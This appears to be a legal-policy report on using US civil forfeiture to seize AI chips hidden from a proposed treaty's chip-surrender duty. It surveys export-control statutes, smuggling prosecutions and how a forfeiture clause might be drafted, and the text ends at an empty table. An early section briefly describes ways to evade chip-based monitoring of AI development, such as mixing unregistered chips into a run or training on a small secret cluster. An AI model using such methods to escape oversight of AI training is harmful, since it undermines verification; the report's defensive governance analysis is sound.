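# Civil forfeiture of undeclared or unsurrendered AI chips

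## Why a chip surrender law would need forfeiture, and what forfeiture is

Civil forfeiture is a legal procedure that lets a government take ownership of property because it is linked to a violation of the law, even if no one is convicted. In the United States, the government usually sues the property itself, so the defendant in a federal case may be a car, an aircraft or a bank balance.

AI chips are processors built mainly for training or running AI models. Some researchers have proposed international agreements that would limit AI development by keeping track of these chips. Under the stricter proposals, private owners would have to declare their chips and either move them into a monitored facility or hand them over. This report calls that requirement a surrender duty. Some owners would hide their chips instead, and a government that had promised other governments a full count would need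 a lawful way to take them. Forfeiture is the tool American law already has for this, though Congress created it for other purposes.

### Why limits on AI start with finding the chips

Training a frontier model takes thousands of AI chips, which are physical objects that inspectors can count. Software and research ideas are much harder to track. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) mainly favor having governments look for chips rather than for the secret data centers that house them. A covert data center may be hard to detect, and as distributed training (running one job across several sites) improves, many small sites will be able to act as one large one. The chip supply chain, however, is concentrated in a few companies. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced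 logic chips.

Even a small hidden stock of chips could matter, because it can supplement legal ones. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) argues that evading a chip registry with unregistered hardware alone would take large-scale smuggling or manufacture. But it also describes an easier method, in which an evader adds older, unregistered chips to registered ones to push a training run over a legal limit without the regulator noticing. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes another, in which a violator does forbidden research on a small secret cluster and then uses a large monitored one for the heavy computing. A surrender law that covered only the largest chip owners would leave both routes open.

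### Article V of the draft agreement

The most complete text for such a duty is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organization that works on the risks of advanced AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt work toward AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The draft would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. Article V, on "chip consolidation", is meant to make those limits enforceable.

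Article V applies to what the draft calls a covered chip cluster, which is a set of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100-equivalents or more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory. An H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a common data-center chip, and is used to compare different makes of chip. Chips count together if they are in the same place, connected by fast links, or working together on a task. Three ordinary eight-chip H100 servers in one building would qualify. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few private individuals own that many.

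The threshold of 16 is a compromise between safety and ease of enforcement. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s running at a realistic but optimistic pace would take 7.3 days to reach the lower training limit and two years to reach the upper one, so an illegal run on unmonitored chips would be possible but slow. A lower threshold would be safer but even harder to police, and they already expect difficulty policing 16.

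A state that joined would have 120 days from the agreement's entry into force to locate each covered cluster, inventory it and bring it into a facility declared to the coalition's technical body. In the same period, the state would file a register of the chips' location, type and quantity, with serial numbers where available, and it would update the register at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval. A broken chip would count as working until the technical body certified its destruction, so a state could not explain missing chips by claiming they had failed and been thrown away. Article V also bars splitting up, concealing or reassigning chips to bring a cluster below the coverage threshold.

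The government would not need to own the chips or the data centers. A large data center could stay where it is, under private ownership, with monitors installed. Owners of smaller clusters might have to ship their chips to a bigger facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers do now. Governments could also buy chips from willing sellers or offer incentives such as subsidized electricity. Owners who comply would mostly face inconvenience and some loss of privacy.

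The draft says little about owners who do not comply. Its obligations fall on states ("Each Party ensures..."), so a private company would owe nothing until its own legislature acted. Article IX calls for a domestic agency with power to penalize forbidden research, but Article V has no matching provision for hidden chips. Scher and colleagues point to American precedents for carrying out a treaty at home: the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, with the Commerce Department's regulations, and the changes Congress made to the Clean Air Act after the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals. They also mention the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment, under which the government may take private property for public use if it pays fair compensation. That would work for reluctant owners who had declared their chips. It is a weak answer to concealment, because an owner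 caught hiding $2 million of chips would get $2 million, the same as an owner who had come forward on the first day.

Article V sets a 120-day deadline for every covered cluster, but an appendix allows more time to find the smallest ones. Its schedule is to find clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on day 1, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and those between 16 and 100 over the following two years. If Congress copied both, the holder of a small undeclared cluster could be in violation for well over a year before anyone expected to find it, so the law would have to deal with chips that had been hidden for a long time and might have changed hands.

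### No surrender duty is in force

All of this is a proposal. Scher and colleagues write that the political will for it does not yet exist, and no state appears to have enacted a surrender duty as of early December 2026. Research from this year still treats the subject as a future matter. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) presents its techniques as useful for export enforcement now and as a possible test for "future international AI agreements". *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares a registry that tracks each chip from factory to destruction with government accounting for nuclear material, and rates the registry feasible in the near term. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce such agreements, covers only technical feasibility, not legal obstacles.

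The chip-tracking bill now in Congress, the Chip Security Act, covers chips that go abroad and would place no requirements on undeclared chips that an American company keeps in the United States. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on March 26, 2026, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026). A version filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would have the Commerce Department require a security mechanism on covered chips sent to, or moved within, a foreign country, so that officials could check whether anyone had diverted them. The bill may well become law soon. On December 3, Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relayed a Politico report that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee now supported a slate of chip bills that committee members want in the year-end defense package.

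State law has not filled the gap either. New York's RAISE Act requires large AI developers to register by January 1, 2027 (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026), but the state will register companies, not hardware.

### Suing a thing and suing a person

American law has two basic ways to respond to a violation that involves property. In an *in personam* action, the government proceeds against a named person or company, in a civil or criminal case, and the judgment binds that party. In an *in rem* action, the defendant is the property itself, and the judgment about who owns it binds everyone, including people who never came to court. No person is accused in an *in rem* action, and someone who asserts an interest in the property and contests its forfeiture is called a claimant.

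In rem forfeiture is old. The Congressional Research Service's *Crime and Forfeiture* (2015), an overview of federal law, mentions the medieval deodand, by which the Crown confiscated an ox or a cart that had killed someone, but traces modern forfeiture chiefly to English statutes on shipping and customs revenue. Colonial authorities used such laws fairly extensively against smugglers, and American governments have used them ever since. With in rem forfeiture, a court could condemn a smuggling ship in Boston harbor, along with its cargo, even if the owner lived across an ocean and could not be summoned. Hidden AI chips could raise the same difficulty if the registered owner turned out to be a foreign shell company or a bankrupt start-up.

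Federal law now offers three routes to forfeiture.

Administrative forfeiture involves no court. Where Congress allows it, the agency that seized the property notifies everyone with an interest in it, and if nobody files a valid claim in time, the agency declares the property forfeited. The Congressional Research Service calls the usual term for these cases, "uncontested", somewhat misleading, because owners have little time to object and can lose their property by missing the deadline.

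In civil judicial forfeiture, the government files an in rem lawsuit, which is a suit against the property itself. In most cases it must show that the property is more likely than not subject to forfeiture. Someone must have committed an offense involving the property, though not necessarily the owner, and a claimant can win by showing that the offense never happened. Traditionally, an owner's innocence was no defense. Congress passed the Civil Asset Forfeiture Reform Act of 2000 (CAFRA) partly because that rule was harsh, and the act, among other things, created a defense for innocent owners.

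Criminal forfeiture is in personam. The court imposes it as part of the sentence after a conviction, and it reaches only the convicted defendant's own interest in the property. An in rem court ordinarily needs actual or constructive possession of the property before it can act, so it usually cannot reach chips that investigators have not found. Criminal forfeiture does not require this control, which is an important advantage when the property is easy to move. If the property cannot be found, the judge can order the defendant to give up other assets in its place or to pay a money judgment.

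A single well-drafted civil forfeiture clause would let the government pursue both civil and criminal forfeiture in court, because 28 U.S.C. 2461(c) allows prosecutors to seek criminal forfeiture on conviction wherever a statute authorizes civil forfeiture. The clause would also have to settle what kind of property an undeclared chip is. Forfeiture law distinguishes contraband, which is illegal to possess at all, from lawful property that somebody has used in a violation. An AI chip in an American data center is currently lawful to own.

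The draft agreement requires a chip to be in a known room under observation. If the owner obeys, a court order to move it there is enough, and ownership need not change. If the owner is defiant, unknown or missing, agents with a warrant could seize the chips, though seizure gives the government custody but not title. Unless it wins a forfeiture case, it must return the chips to an owner who may lawfully hold them. Forfeiture gives the government title, so it can place the chips in a monitored facility, sell them or destroy them without anyone's consent. The prospect of losing chips also gives other owners a reason to declare theirs, though the strength of that reason depends largely on how many hidden chips investigators could trace.

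### Sixty-four chips in a rented cage

A hypothetical case shows why the choice of route matters. Suppose Congress has enacted the terms of Article V and the 120 days have passed. A start-up is running 64 H100-equivalents, worth $2 million at 2025 prices, in a cage (a locked, fenced-off area) that it rents in a commercial data center. It has not declared any chips. The chips belong to a leasing company, which has pledged them as security for a $1.2 million loan. Neither the leasing company nor its lender helped hide them. The example leaves open what each of them knew or should have asked.

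The cluster is four times the limit. On the assumptions Scher and colleagues use, it could reach the upper training threshold in about six months. It would also be hard to spot from outside, because 64 H100s at 700 watts each draw only about 45 kilowatts. Scher and colleagues would not use satellites or power monitoring to find clusters this small. They would rely on mandatory reporting, sales records, inspections, sting operations and watching the black market. The start-up might also be tempted to rent three more cages in other buildings and put 16 chips in each of the four, so that each lot was exactly at the limit. The ban on splitting is meant to prevent this.

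Suppose investigators find the cage. If prosecutors convict the start-up, the court can fine it and imprison any managers convicted alongside it, but criminal forfeiture would take only the start-up's interest in the chips, which is whatever remains of its lease. The hardware would go back to the leasing company, which might declare it promptly or might rent it to another customer who asks no questions. If the government sues the chips instead and wins against every claimant, it gets all 64. But then the leasing company loses a $2 million asset while still owing $1.2 million on it, and the lender loses its security, while the start-up that hid the chips loses only the use of machines it never owned. The leasing company could sue the start-up for the loss, but it could recover only what the start-up is able to pay.

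The drafter of a surrender law has to decide whether the government should act against the chips, the people who hid them, or both.

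## What export-control and customs law can already seize

In May and June 2025, federal agents seized more than a thousand Nvidia chips from two shipments in New Jersey. They could do this without a surrender law because they had reason to believe the chips were bound for China. American law puts few limits on who may own an AI chip inside the country and mostly restricts where the owner may send it.

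The main statute is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which covers exports of civilian and dual-use technology. Under ECRA, the Commerce Department issues the Export Administration Regulations, which list controlled items and specify which destinations and buyers require a license. *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), an affidavit by a Commerce Department agent, lists Nvidia's A100, H100 and H200 among the items that needed a license for China at the time of the shipments it describes. The rules also cover reexports, which are shipments of American items from one foreign country to another.

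Six provisions give the government some way to take chips that break these rules. Four of them work without a conviction.

| Provision | What the government can take | Link to a violation | Conviction needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 U.S.C. 401 | The goods, and the vessel, vehicle or aircraft carrying them | An unlawful export, under way or intended (for some officers, also a completed one) | No |
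| 19 U.S.C. 1595a(d) | The goods, their proceeds or value, and property used to help the export | An unlawful export or an attempt at one | No |
| 50 U.S.C. 4820(a)(5) and (j), part of ECRA | Controlled items that Commerce agents seize, and conveyances they believe are carrying unlawful exports | The item is "subject to controls"; whether that is enough is open to argument | No |
| 18 U.S.C. 981(a)(1)(A) and (C) | Property involved in money laundering; proceeds of certain listed crimes | A laundering offense or a listed crime, such as smuggling goods out of the country | No |
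| 50 U.S.C. 4819(d), part of ECRA | The convicted person's own property: the exported item, the means used and the gross proceeds | A willful violation of an export control | Yes |
| 13 U.S.C. 305 | The convicted person's interest in the goods and in tangible property used for the export, plus proceeds | A knowingly false or missing export filing | Yes |

### Taking the goods without convicting anyone

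The oldest of these provisions is 22 U.S.C. 401, *Illegal exportation of war materials*, which Congress passed in June 1917. Despite its heading, it covers arms "or other articles", which is broad enough to include AI chips. Officers may seize goods before they move if they have probable cause to believe that someone intends to export them unlawfully. In 1953, Congress extended the section to goods that had already left.

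In 1997 Congress gave the Commerce Department its own, narrower seizure power under section 401. Commerce may seize a commodity that "is intended to be or is being exported" unlawfully. This wording does not cover goods already exported, which Treasury and Justice Department officers can still seize. Anything that officers seize under the section "shall be forfeited" through customs-law procedures. These include remission, in which the agency may choose to return forfeited property or its value. Section 401 is on the customs carve-out, a list of statutes to which CAFRA's protections for owners do not apply.

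Title 19, which holds most customs law, is on the carve-out too. Section 1595a(d) of that title overlaps heavily with section 401 but covers more of the property connected to the goods. Prosecutors summarize it in the Justice Department's *United States' Verified Complaint for Forfeiture in Rem* (2026) as covering merchandise that someone sends or tries to send out of the country contrary to law, the proceeds or value of that merchandise, and property used to help, including property used in its "receipt, purchase, transportation, concealment, or sale" before export. A truck that carries chips to the airport for illegal export is therefore forfeitable along with the chips.

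ECRA has its own civil forfeiture clause, in a different section from the criminal one. Under 50 U.S.C. 4820(a)(5), Commerce agents may "inspect, search, detain, seize" items subject to ECRA's controls. Subsection (j) makes whatever they seize subject to forfeiture, using the procedures of 18 U.S.C. 981. The customs carve-out does not list this clause, so the owner of a given shipment of chips could have different rights depending on whether the government's lawyers choose section 401 or section 4820(j).

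The general civil forfeiture statute, 18 U.S.C. 981, applies to chips mainly because it covers property "involved in" money laundering. Sending funds into the United States to promote smuggling is a form of laundering, and in most of the chip cases the buyers' money came from abroad. A prosecutor can therefore argue that the chips bought with that money were "involved in" laundering. The statute also covers the proceeds of listed crimes, but that provision fits a smuggler's bank account better than the chips.

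### Taking a convicted person's share

Under ECRA's criminal forfeiture clause, 50 U.S.C. 4819(d), a person convicted of willfully violating an export control forfeits the item exported or intended for export, anything used to commit the violation, and the gross proceeds. Each of these must be "the person's property", so leased chips stay with the lessor. Congress took the forfeiture procedure from drug law but left out the presumption that property a convicted person acquired during the crime came from the crime.

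Exporters must file a declaration for most goods worth $2,500 or more, and for anything that needs a license. Under 13 U.S.C. 305, *Penalties for unlawful export information activities*, someone who knowingly files a false declaration, or fails to file one, can go to prison for up to five years and forfeits any interest in the goods. This charge is often easier to prove than an ECRA violation because prosecutors need to show only that the exporter knew the form was false, not that the exporter willfully broke a licensing rule.

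Neither of these clauses allows civil forfeiture, because 28 U.S.C. 2461(c) does not turn criminal forfeiture clauses into civil ones. If the suspect is abroad, dead or acquitted, the government has to use one of the provisions that need no conviction.

### Chips that agents caught before export

Operation Gatekeeper, which prosecutors in Houston announced in December 2025, seems to have produced the largest publicly known American seizure of AI chips. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Texas businessman Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. The government seized more than $50 million in hardware and cash across the whole investigation.

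Fox's affidavit itemizes much of the hardware. On May 13, 2025, agents emptied a leased New Jersey warehouse of about $30.3 million in equipment, including 91 circuit boards with eight H200s each. Those 728 chips are about 45 times the draft agreement's 16-chip threshold. The intended recipient thought a thief had taken the goods, and to get them back, an associate agreed to pay $1 million into an account the government had set up. The following month, Commerce detained 85 A100s worth about $663,000, two days before they were due to fly out of Newark.

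Neither shipment had left the country, but the chips could be seized under Section 401 because there was evidence that they were intended for export. An undercover agent had watched two men cover Nvidia's labels with false ones, and one of them told the agent that this was for "export purposes". Investigators also had shipping records for similar goods that had gone to Hong Kong under false descriptions.

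Ownership was much harder to establish. Commerce sent its detention notice to a lawyer for a Colorado company that had claimed the New Jersey goods. According to Fox, the people behind the shipment then discussed which company should pose as the buyer, and considered inventing a chain of sales and leases to explain why the chips were there. One of their documents described the Colorado company as a shell that could not survive close scrutiny. Fox swore the affidavit to support a charge against Benlin Yuan, the head of a Virginia IT company, so these remain allegations. But they suggest that some of the lessors who come forward under a surrender law will exist only on paper, and the statute's protection for innocent lessors will have to account for them.

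Agents arrested Hsu in May 2025 (KEDT, 2025), and he and his company pleaded guilty on October 10, about five months after the New Jersey seizure. He faced up to ten years for smuggling and five on an export charge, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend Man Pleads Guilty to Smuggling AI Chips to China*. The five-year maximum matches 13 U.S.C. 305, so prosecutors seem to have accepted a plea to the paperwork offense instead of an ECRA violation. If so, ECRA's criminal forfeiture clause does not apply to Hsu, and the clause in section 305 covers only his own interest in the goods. The New Jersey hardware apparently belonged to someone else, so the government would probably need a civil forfeiture to get title to it. No such forfeiture order seems to be public. The court set Hsu's sentencing for February 18, 2026, and the press does not seem to have reported the result.

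The $50 million seized overstates how much agents recovered of the $160 million in Hsu's scheme. It includes cash, and at least some of the hardware came from shipments that other people arranged. The two batches that Fox describes come to about $31 million.

In Florida, prosecutors are using ECRA's criminal clause. The Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) describes an indictment of four people who allegedly used a company with a real-estate name as a front to get 400 A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two later shipments, one of 50 H200s and one of ten supercomputers containing H100s. The indictment seeks forfeiture of the 50 H200s as an item intended for unlawful export, in wording close to section 4819(d). Because this clause is criminal, the government needs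 a conviction before it can take title under it.

### Chips that had already left

In the bigger cases, the hardware was out of reach before anyone made an arrest. On October 1, 2026, agents arrested Greg Lui, who owns a computer reseller near Los Angeles. The Justice Department accuses him of sending more than $300 million of servers to China (*California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). According to Kovar's *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (2026), the shipments date from 2023 and 2024 and passed through Malaysia and Singapore. In one transaction, Lui allegedly ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million. His company received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping firms in ten months of 2024. With the servers in China, that money is the more realistic target for forfeiture. The case has not yet gone to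 trial.

The Super Micro case is larger. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) reports that three men connected with the server maker allegedly sold $2.5 billion of servers to a firm in Southeast Asia, which sent $510 million of them on to China. Prosecutors have not charged the company. They also allege that the buyers deceived inspectors about more than 2,000 servers that had already left, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). One defendant, the broker Willy Sun, pleaded guilty on November 12, 2026, and is due to be sentenced in September 2027. The company's co-founder, Wally Liaw, has pleaded not guilty, and a third man is at large in Taiwan. The restrained property EconoTimes mentions is two frozen bank accounts.

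Once chips are abroad, recovering them usually depends on another country's officers. On October 15, 2026, Malaysian customs found 30 servers in the free-trade zone of Kuala Lumpur's airport, in transit between two Asian countries. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips* values them at just over $12 million, and all the seizures linked to the same suspected syndicate at $25 million. Malaysia acted under its own law and used none of the American provisions. The seizure is less than two months old, and no outcome has been reported. In Taiwan, prosecutors indicted nine people in August over 130 servers with Nvidia's newer B300 chips. According to EconoTimes, the prosecutors allege that 74 of the servers reached China.

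Sentences for illegally exporting AI chips have been rare so far. On June 12, 2026, a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese national to a year and a day in prison for conspiring to export AI chips (Clough 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*). ECRA allows up to 20 years. This may be the case in which the Justice Department charged two Chinese nationals in Los Angeles in August 2025 with exporting tens of millions of dollars' worth of chips, but the match is unconfirmed.

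Dennis puts the diverted chips and servers in four of these cases (Florida, Gatekeeper, Lui and Super Micro) at $974 million. The roughly $50 million from Gatekeeper is about 5 percent of that, and the 50 H200s in Florida would barely change the share. The comparison is rough, because Dennis's total includes attempted exports and, for Florida, counts wire payments instead of hardware. Prosecutors may also have recovered more than they have announced. Still, it is fairly clear that the government gets hardware through forfeiture when agents arrive before the plane leaves, and otherwise mostly gets money. A surrender law would have an advantage here, because chips hidden in the United States remain within reach of American courts until they leave.

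### A lawsuit against two shipping containers

As of early December 2026, prosecutors seem not to have filed a free-standing in rem complaint against AI chips. This is probably because agents who found chips usually found suspects too, so prosecutors could include the forfeiture in an indictment.

The closest model for a chip forfeiture is the complaint the Justice Department filed in Washington on January 15, 2026, against two shipping containers and their contents. The containers hold "mission crew trainers", mobile classrooms for teaching crews to operate military aircraft. The government alleges that the Test Flying Academy of South Africa built the trainers for the Chinese military. According to the complaint, the academy and its associates exported American flight-simulator software to South Africa without a license, added restricted technical data about the Boeing P-8, a Navy patrol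 aircraft, and sent the finished trainers toward China. In June 2023, the Commerce Department had put the academy on its Entity List, which names foreign parties that need a license for American goods.

The only defendants are the containers. The government does not have to extradite anyone from South Africa or China to win. It pleads several independent grounds, any one of which could be enough:

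- 18 U.S.C. 981(a)(1)(A), for property involved in money laundering, because buyers outside the country paid for the software through an American bank account.
- 18 U.S.C. 981(a)(1)(C), for proceeds of smuggling and of arms-export violations.
- 50 U.S.C. 4820(j), for property that Commerce agents seized under ECRA.
- 22 U.S.C. 401, together with a State Department regulation on defense articles.
- 19 U.S.C. 1595a(d), for merchandise exported contrary to law.

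Most of this would also apply to a container of smuggled AI chips. The arms-export grounds would not, because the chips in these cases fall under Commerce's rules for dual-use goods. Both section 981 claims would then have to rest on smuggling. The theory that the goods are themselves "proceeds" would probably be the weakest, since a smuggler's proceeds are normally what the buyer paid.

An in rem complaint has to identify its defendant, which would be harder for chips than for the containers. The containers have identification numbers, and in another case, the Justice Department's *Verified Complaint for Forfeiture in Rem* identifies a Dassault Falcon jet by serial number and tail number. In the New Jersey warehouse, however, Commerce agents could not tell the model of 23 of the boards they detained because somebody had altered the labels. A court would probably accept a description by location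 and quantity, but without serial numbers it is harder to match the chips to a sales record or a genuine owner.

Suing the property can also be slow. In an export case that FindLaw reproduces, the Department of Homeland Security seized about $299,000 on October 30, 2017, from a company that had been paid for goods allegedly meant for Russia. The government filed its in rem complaint on October 28, 2022, two days short of five years later. AI chips held that long would be several generations out of date and would lose more of their value than cash does.

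### Chips that stay in the country

The start-up with 64 undeclared chips in a rented cage uses them itself and has no plan to send them anywhere. If Congress imposed a surrender duty but wrote no forfeiture clause, could the government forfeit the chips under existing law?

Most of the provisions plainly do not apply to the start-up. Sections 401 and 1595a(d) require an export or an attempted export, though under section 401 an intended export is enough. Section 1595a(d) also covers concealment, but only of goods before an export. Section 305 concerns export filings, and the start-up has no export to declare. Section 4819(d) requires a conviction for violating an export control, and keeping a chip in Virginia or Texas does not violate one.

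ECRA reaches less domestic conduct than some of its language suggests. The act covers "in-country transfer", but defines it as a change of use or user within a foreign country, so moving chips from one American building to another doesn't count. Another clause makes it unlawful to "conceal, store, use" a controlled item, though only with knowledge of an export violation connected to it. ECRA also penalizes failure to comply with the reporting requirements in Commerce's regulations, but Commerce probably couldn't create the whole surrender duty by regulation. The authority Fox quotes in the affidavit is to control the "export, reexport, and in-country transfer" of items. That could plausibly support reports that help Commerce track exports, but probably not a rule that chips must move to a monitored facility in Ohio whether or not anyone wants to export them.

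The government's best argument rests on section 4820(a)(5), which lets Commerce seize items that are "subject to controls" under ECRA. An H100 is on the control list wherever it is. The words about unlawful exports come later in the sentence, where they most naturally describe the ships and trucks that agents may also seize. If a court read the clause literally, agents could take the 64 chips from the cage, and section 4820(j) would make them subject to forfeiture, even though nobody had violated an export rule.

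A court would probably reject that reading. Commerce has these powers only "in order to enforce" ECRA, and seizing a chip that nobody is exporting does not enforce an export law. Section 4820(j) also allows forfeiture only "in accordance with applicable law", which can be read as requiring some other legal ground. The literal reading would also let Commerce seize the equipment of every large cloud company without alleging any wrongdoing, because nearly every advanced AI chip in an American data center is a controlled item. Congress is unlikely to have granted such a broad power in half a sentence. The container case is unlikely to settle the question, because the government pleads section 4820(j) there alongside detailed allegations of unlawful exports.

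Section 981 could apply if the start-up had also committed some other crime. If it lied to a supplier to get the chips, that might be wire fraud, and the chips might be the proceeds. A separate customs provision, 19 U.S.C. 1595a(c), covers goods smuggled into the country. Investigators would be right to look for offenses like these, but they couldn't count on finding one, because an owner who bought chips honestly in 2025 and decided to hide them later would have committed neither fraud nor smuggling.

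An intention to export chips is grounds for seizure only if the export would be unlawful, and the rules on that keep changing. In December 2025, the month prosecutors announced Gatekeeper, President Trump said that H200s could be sold to China with a 25 percent fee, according to PC Gamer's *The US gov shut down a $160 million smuggling operation*. Rules have since tightened elsewhere. On November 16, 2026, Commerce said that exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need a license unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States, according to EconoTimes. Before such a rule, agents might have had no grounds to seize the 64 chips if the plan was to ship them openly to a real customer in Kuala Lumpur. If a surrender law relied on export controls for its seizure power, that power would grow or shrink each time the government changed its trade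 policy.

The gap already matters, even without a surrender duty. The Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) relays a CBS News investigation into US-based, Chinese-owned companies that have obtained advanced Nvidia chips. Some of them later leased or sold chips to companies in Southeast Asia. A sale to a company in the United States is ordinarily not an export, even if the company's owners are in Beijing. Agents who suspect such a buyer can investigate, but they need evidence of an unlawful export before they can seize the chips under the export laws, and there may never be any if the buyer hides the chips to use them in the United States.

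## Drafting the clause that makes an undeclared chip forfeitable

Existing law would probably not let the government take chips that an owner hides and uses at home, so Congress would have to write a new forfeiture clause. It could borrow heavily from older clauses that make undeclared baggage, unregistered machine guns and unjustified stocks of germs forfeitable without a conviction. But in those clauses Congress did not have to deal with property that is lawful in small numbers but unlawful in a cluster, which causes most of the drafting difficulty.

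### Choosing the trigger

Failure to declare is the easiest trigger to prove, and customs law has used it since 1922. Under section 1497 of title 19 of the U.S. Code, an article that an arriving traveler leaves out of a required declaration is forfeitable, and the traveler also owes a penalty equal to its value. In June 1969, Francisco Klementova entered the country without declaring a lot of emeralds and a ring. A court acquitted Klementova of smuggling because prosecutors had not proved an intent to defraud. The government then sued to forfeit the jewels, and in *One Lot Emerald Cut Stones v. United States* (1972) the U.S. Supreme Court held that the acquittal did not bar forfeiture, because section 1497 requires proof only that the goods came in undeclared. With chips, agents would get most of the proof they need by comparing the serial numbers in a cage with the register.

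The drawback is that the clause would treat a university lab that accidentally left a few boards off its inventory the same as a smuggler. Section 1497 softens this by letting travelers avoid forfeiting an article if they mention it before the baggage examination begins. Travelers at an airport have only a few minutes to do this, but the owner of a hidden cluster could wait for years and declare it when an inspector arrived. A chip law should therefore end the chance to declare as soon as agents give notice of an inspection or start one.

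Owners also need an initial period to declare chips they already have. In 1968, according to a note in the U.S. Code (2011), Congress gave people thirty days to register firearms they already had. Prosecutors could not use the registration details against them for earlier or concurrent violations, which also reduces the self-incrimination problem. But that protection covered only natural persons, and most owners of AI chips are companies.

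A different trigger is a missed surrender deadline, which the US government used when it called in private gold in 1933. This would cover an owner who declares a cluster but keeps training on it in the old location. It could also penalize owners who have done nothing wrong. Scher and colleagues expect that locating large data centers could take days or weeks and that moving chips could take longer, because governments might have to build more monitored space. If there were no room by a deadline on day 120, every owner waiting for a place would be in default. It would be fairer to count the deadline from a written order that names a facility with room for the chips.

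Requiring knowing concealment comes closest to targeting the conduct the law is meant to punish, and it spares careless owners. But it also requires the government to prove what someone knew, when the main advantage of civil forfeiture is that no defendant has to appear. If a dissolved shell company rented the data center cage, the government may never find out who decided not to declare the chips. In the emerald case, the government failed to prove intent but could still pursue forfeiture on the same facts under a rule that didn't require it.

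Failure to declare a chip is probably the best trigger for forfeiture, with disobeying a specific order as a second one. Knowing concealment can be the criminal offense. The forfeiture clause and the criminal offense should go in separate parts of the statute, because the Supreme Court gave some weight to placement when it decided that section 1497 was a civil sanction. Congress had put that section among the tariff law's administrative provisions and smuggling among the enforcement provisions.

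Congress could also leave forfeiture out and rely on fines, as it did for reporting failures in the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998*. A company that willfully fails to file a required report under that act faces a civil penalty of up to $5,000, and a knowing violation can bring a criminal fine and up to a year in prison. One H100 cost about six times that $5,000 in 2025, so a chip owner could treat the civil penalty as a running expense.

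### Is an undeclared chip contraband?

The answer matters most when the government has made a mistake. In December 1960, Pennsylvania liquor officers stopped George McGonigle's Plymouth, which was riding low in the rear, and found 31 cases of liquor without state tax seals. They had no warrant, and the trial judge found that they had no probable cause. The Supreme Court held that the state could not rely on evidence from an illegal search to forfeit the car.

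In *One 1958 Plymouth Sedan v. Pennsylvania* (1965), Justice Goldberg distinguished two earlier cases, one about narcotics and the other about an unregistered still. The Court had remarked in those cases that the government need not return such things even after seizing them illegally. Goldberg explained that possessing these things, which are contraband per se, is itself a crime, so returning them would put the owner in violation again. But he saw "nothing even remotely criminal in possessing an automobile", and the car's owner, McGonigle, stood to lose it only because of what he had allegedly carried in it. Goldberg called such property derivative contraband.

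An undeclared chip fits neither description well. It is a useful, ordinary product, like the car. But if the government returned it to the cage where agents found it, the violation would start again, as it would with the still.

A federal appeals court has since recognized a category in between. CAFRA denies its innocent-owner defense to anyone claiming "contraband or other property that it is illegal to possess". In *United States v. 144,774 Pounds of Blue King Crab*, Judge Silverman (2005) applied those words to frozen crab that an American company had imported. The government alleged that a Russian transport ship had taken on the crab with its monitoring system switched off, which broke Russian law. The Lacey Act makes it unlawful to import or receive wildlife taken or transported in violation of foreign law. Silverman held that property that is not inherently illegal, such as crab, can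 become illegal to possess because of outside circumstances, as cigarettes can when they lack a tax stamp. He did not decide what "contraband" means.

An undeclared H100 looks a lot like an unstamped cigarette. Silverman's opinion binds federal trial courts only in the Ninth Circuit, but that circuit includes California, where much of the AI industry is. Elsewhere, the result may depend on the verb Congress chooses. If the statute makes it unlawful to *possess* an undeclared chip, a court that agrees with Silverman will treat the chip as illegal property. If the statute only orders the owner to *file* a declaration, the owner has broken a duty, but the chip is arguably still lawful.

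Classifying undeclared chips as contraband would let the government keep them even after an unlawful search. It would also leave much less to gain from inventing a lessor to claim them, as the New Jersey suspects allegedly considered doing. But unlike heroin, an undeclared chip can be made lawful if its owner fills in a form. Contraband status would also take the innocent-owner defense away from genuine lessors and lenders.

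A narrower rule would keep most of the benefit. The statute could treat the chips as lawful property involved in a violation, but let the government return them only to a monitored facility. CAFRA already has a similar restriction: when the government misses its deadline for notifying owners, it normally has to return the property, but not to a person who cannot legally possess it.

### How four existing clauses would treat the 64 chips

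The four models are 19 U.S.C. 1497 on undeclared baggage, 26 U.S.C. 5861 and 5872 on unregistered firearms, 18 U.S.C. 176 on biological agents, and 18 U.S.C. 229B on chemical weapons. The table applies each to the start-up hiding 64 leased chips in a rented cage, as if Congress had copied the clause and changed only the name of the property.

| Model | What makes property forfeitable | Conviction needed? | Result for the 64 chips |
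|---|---|---|---|
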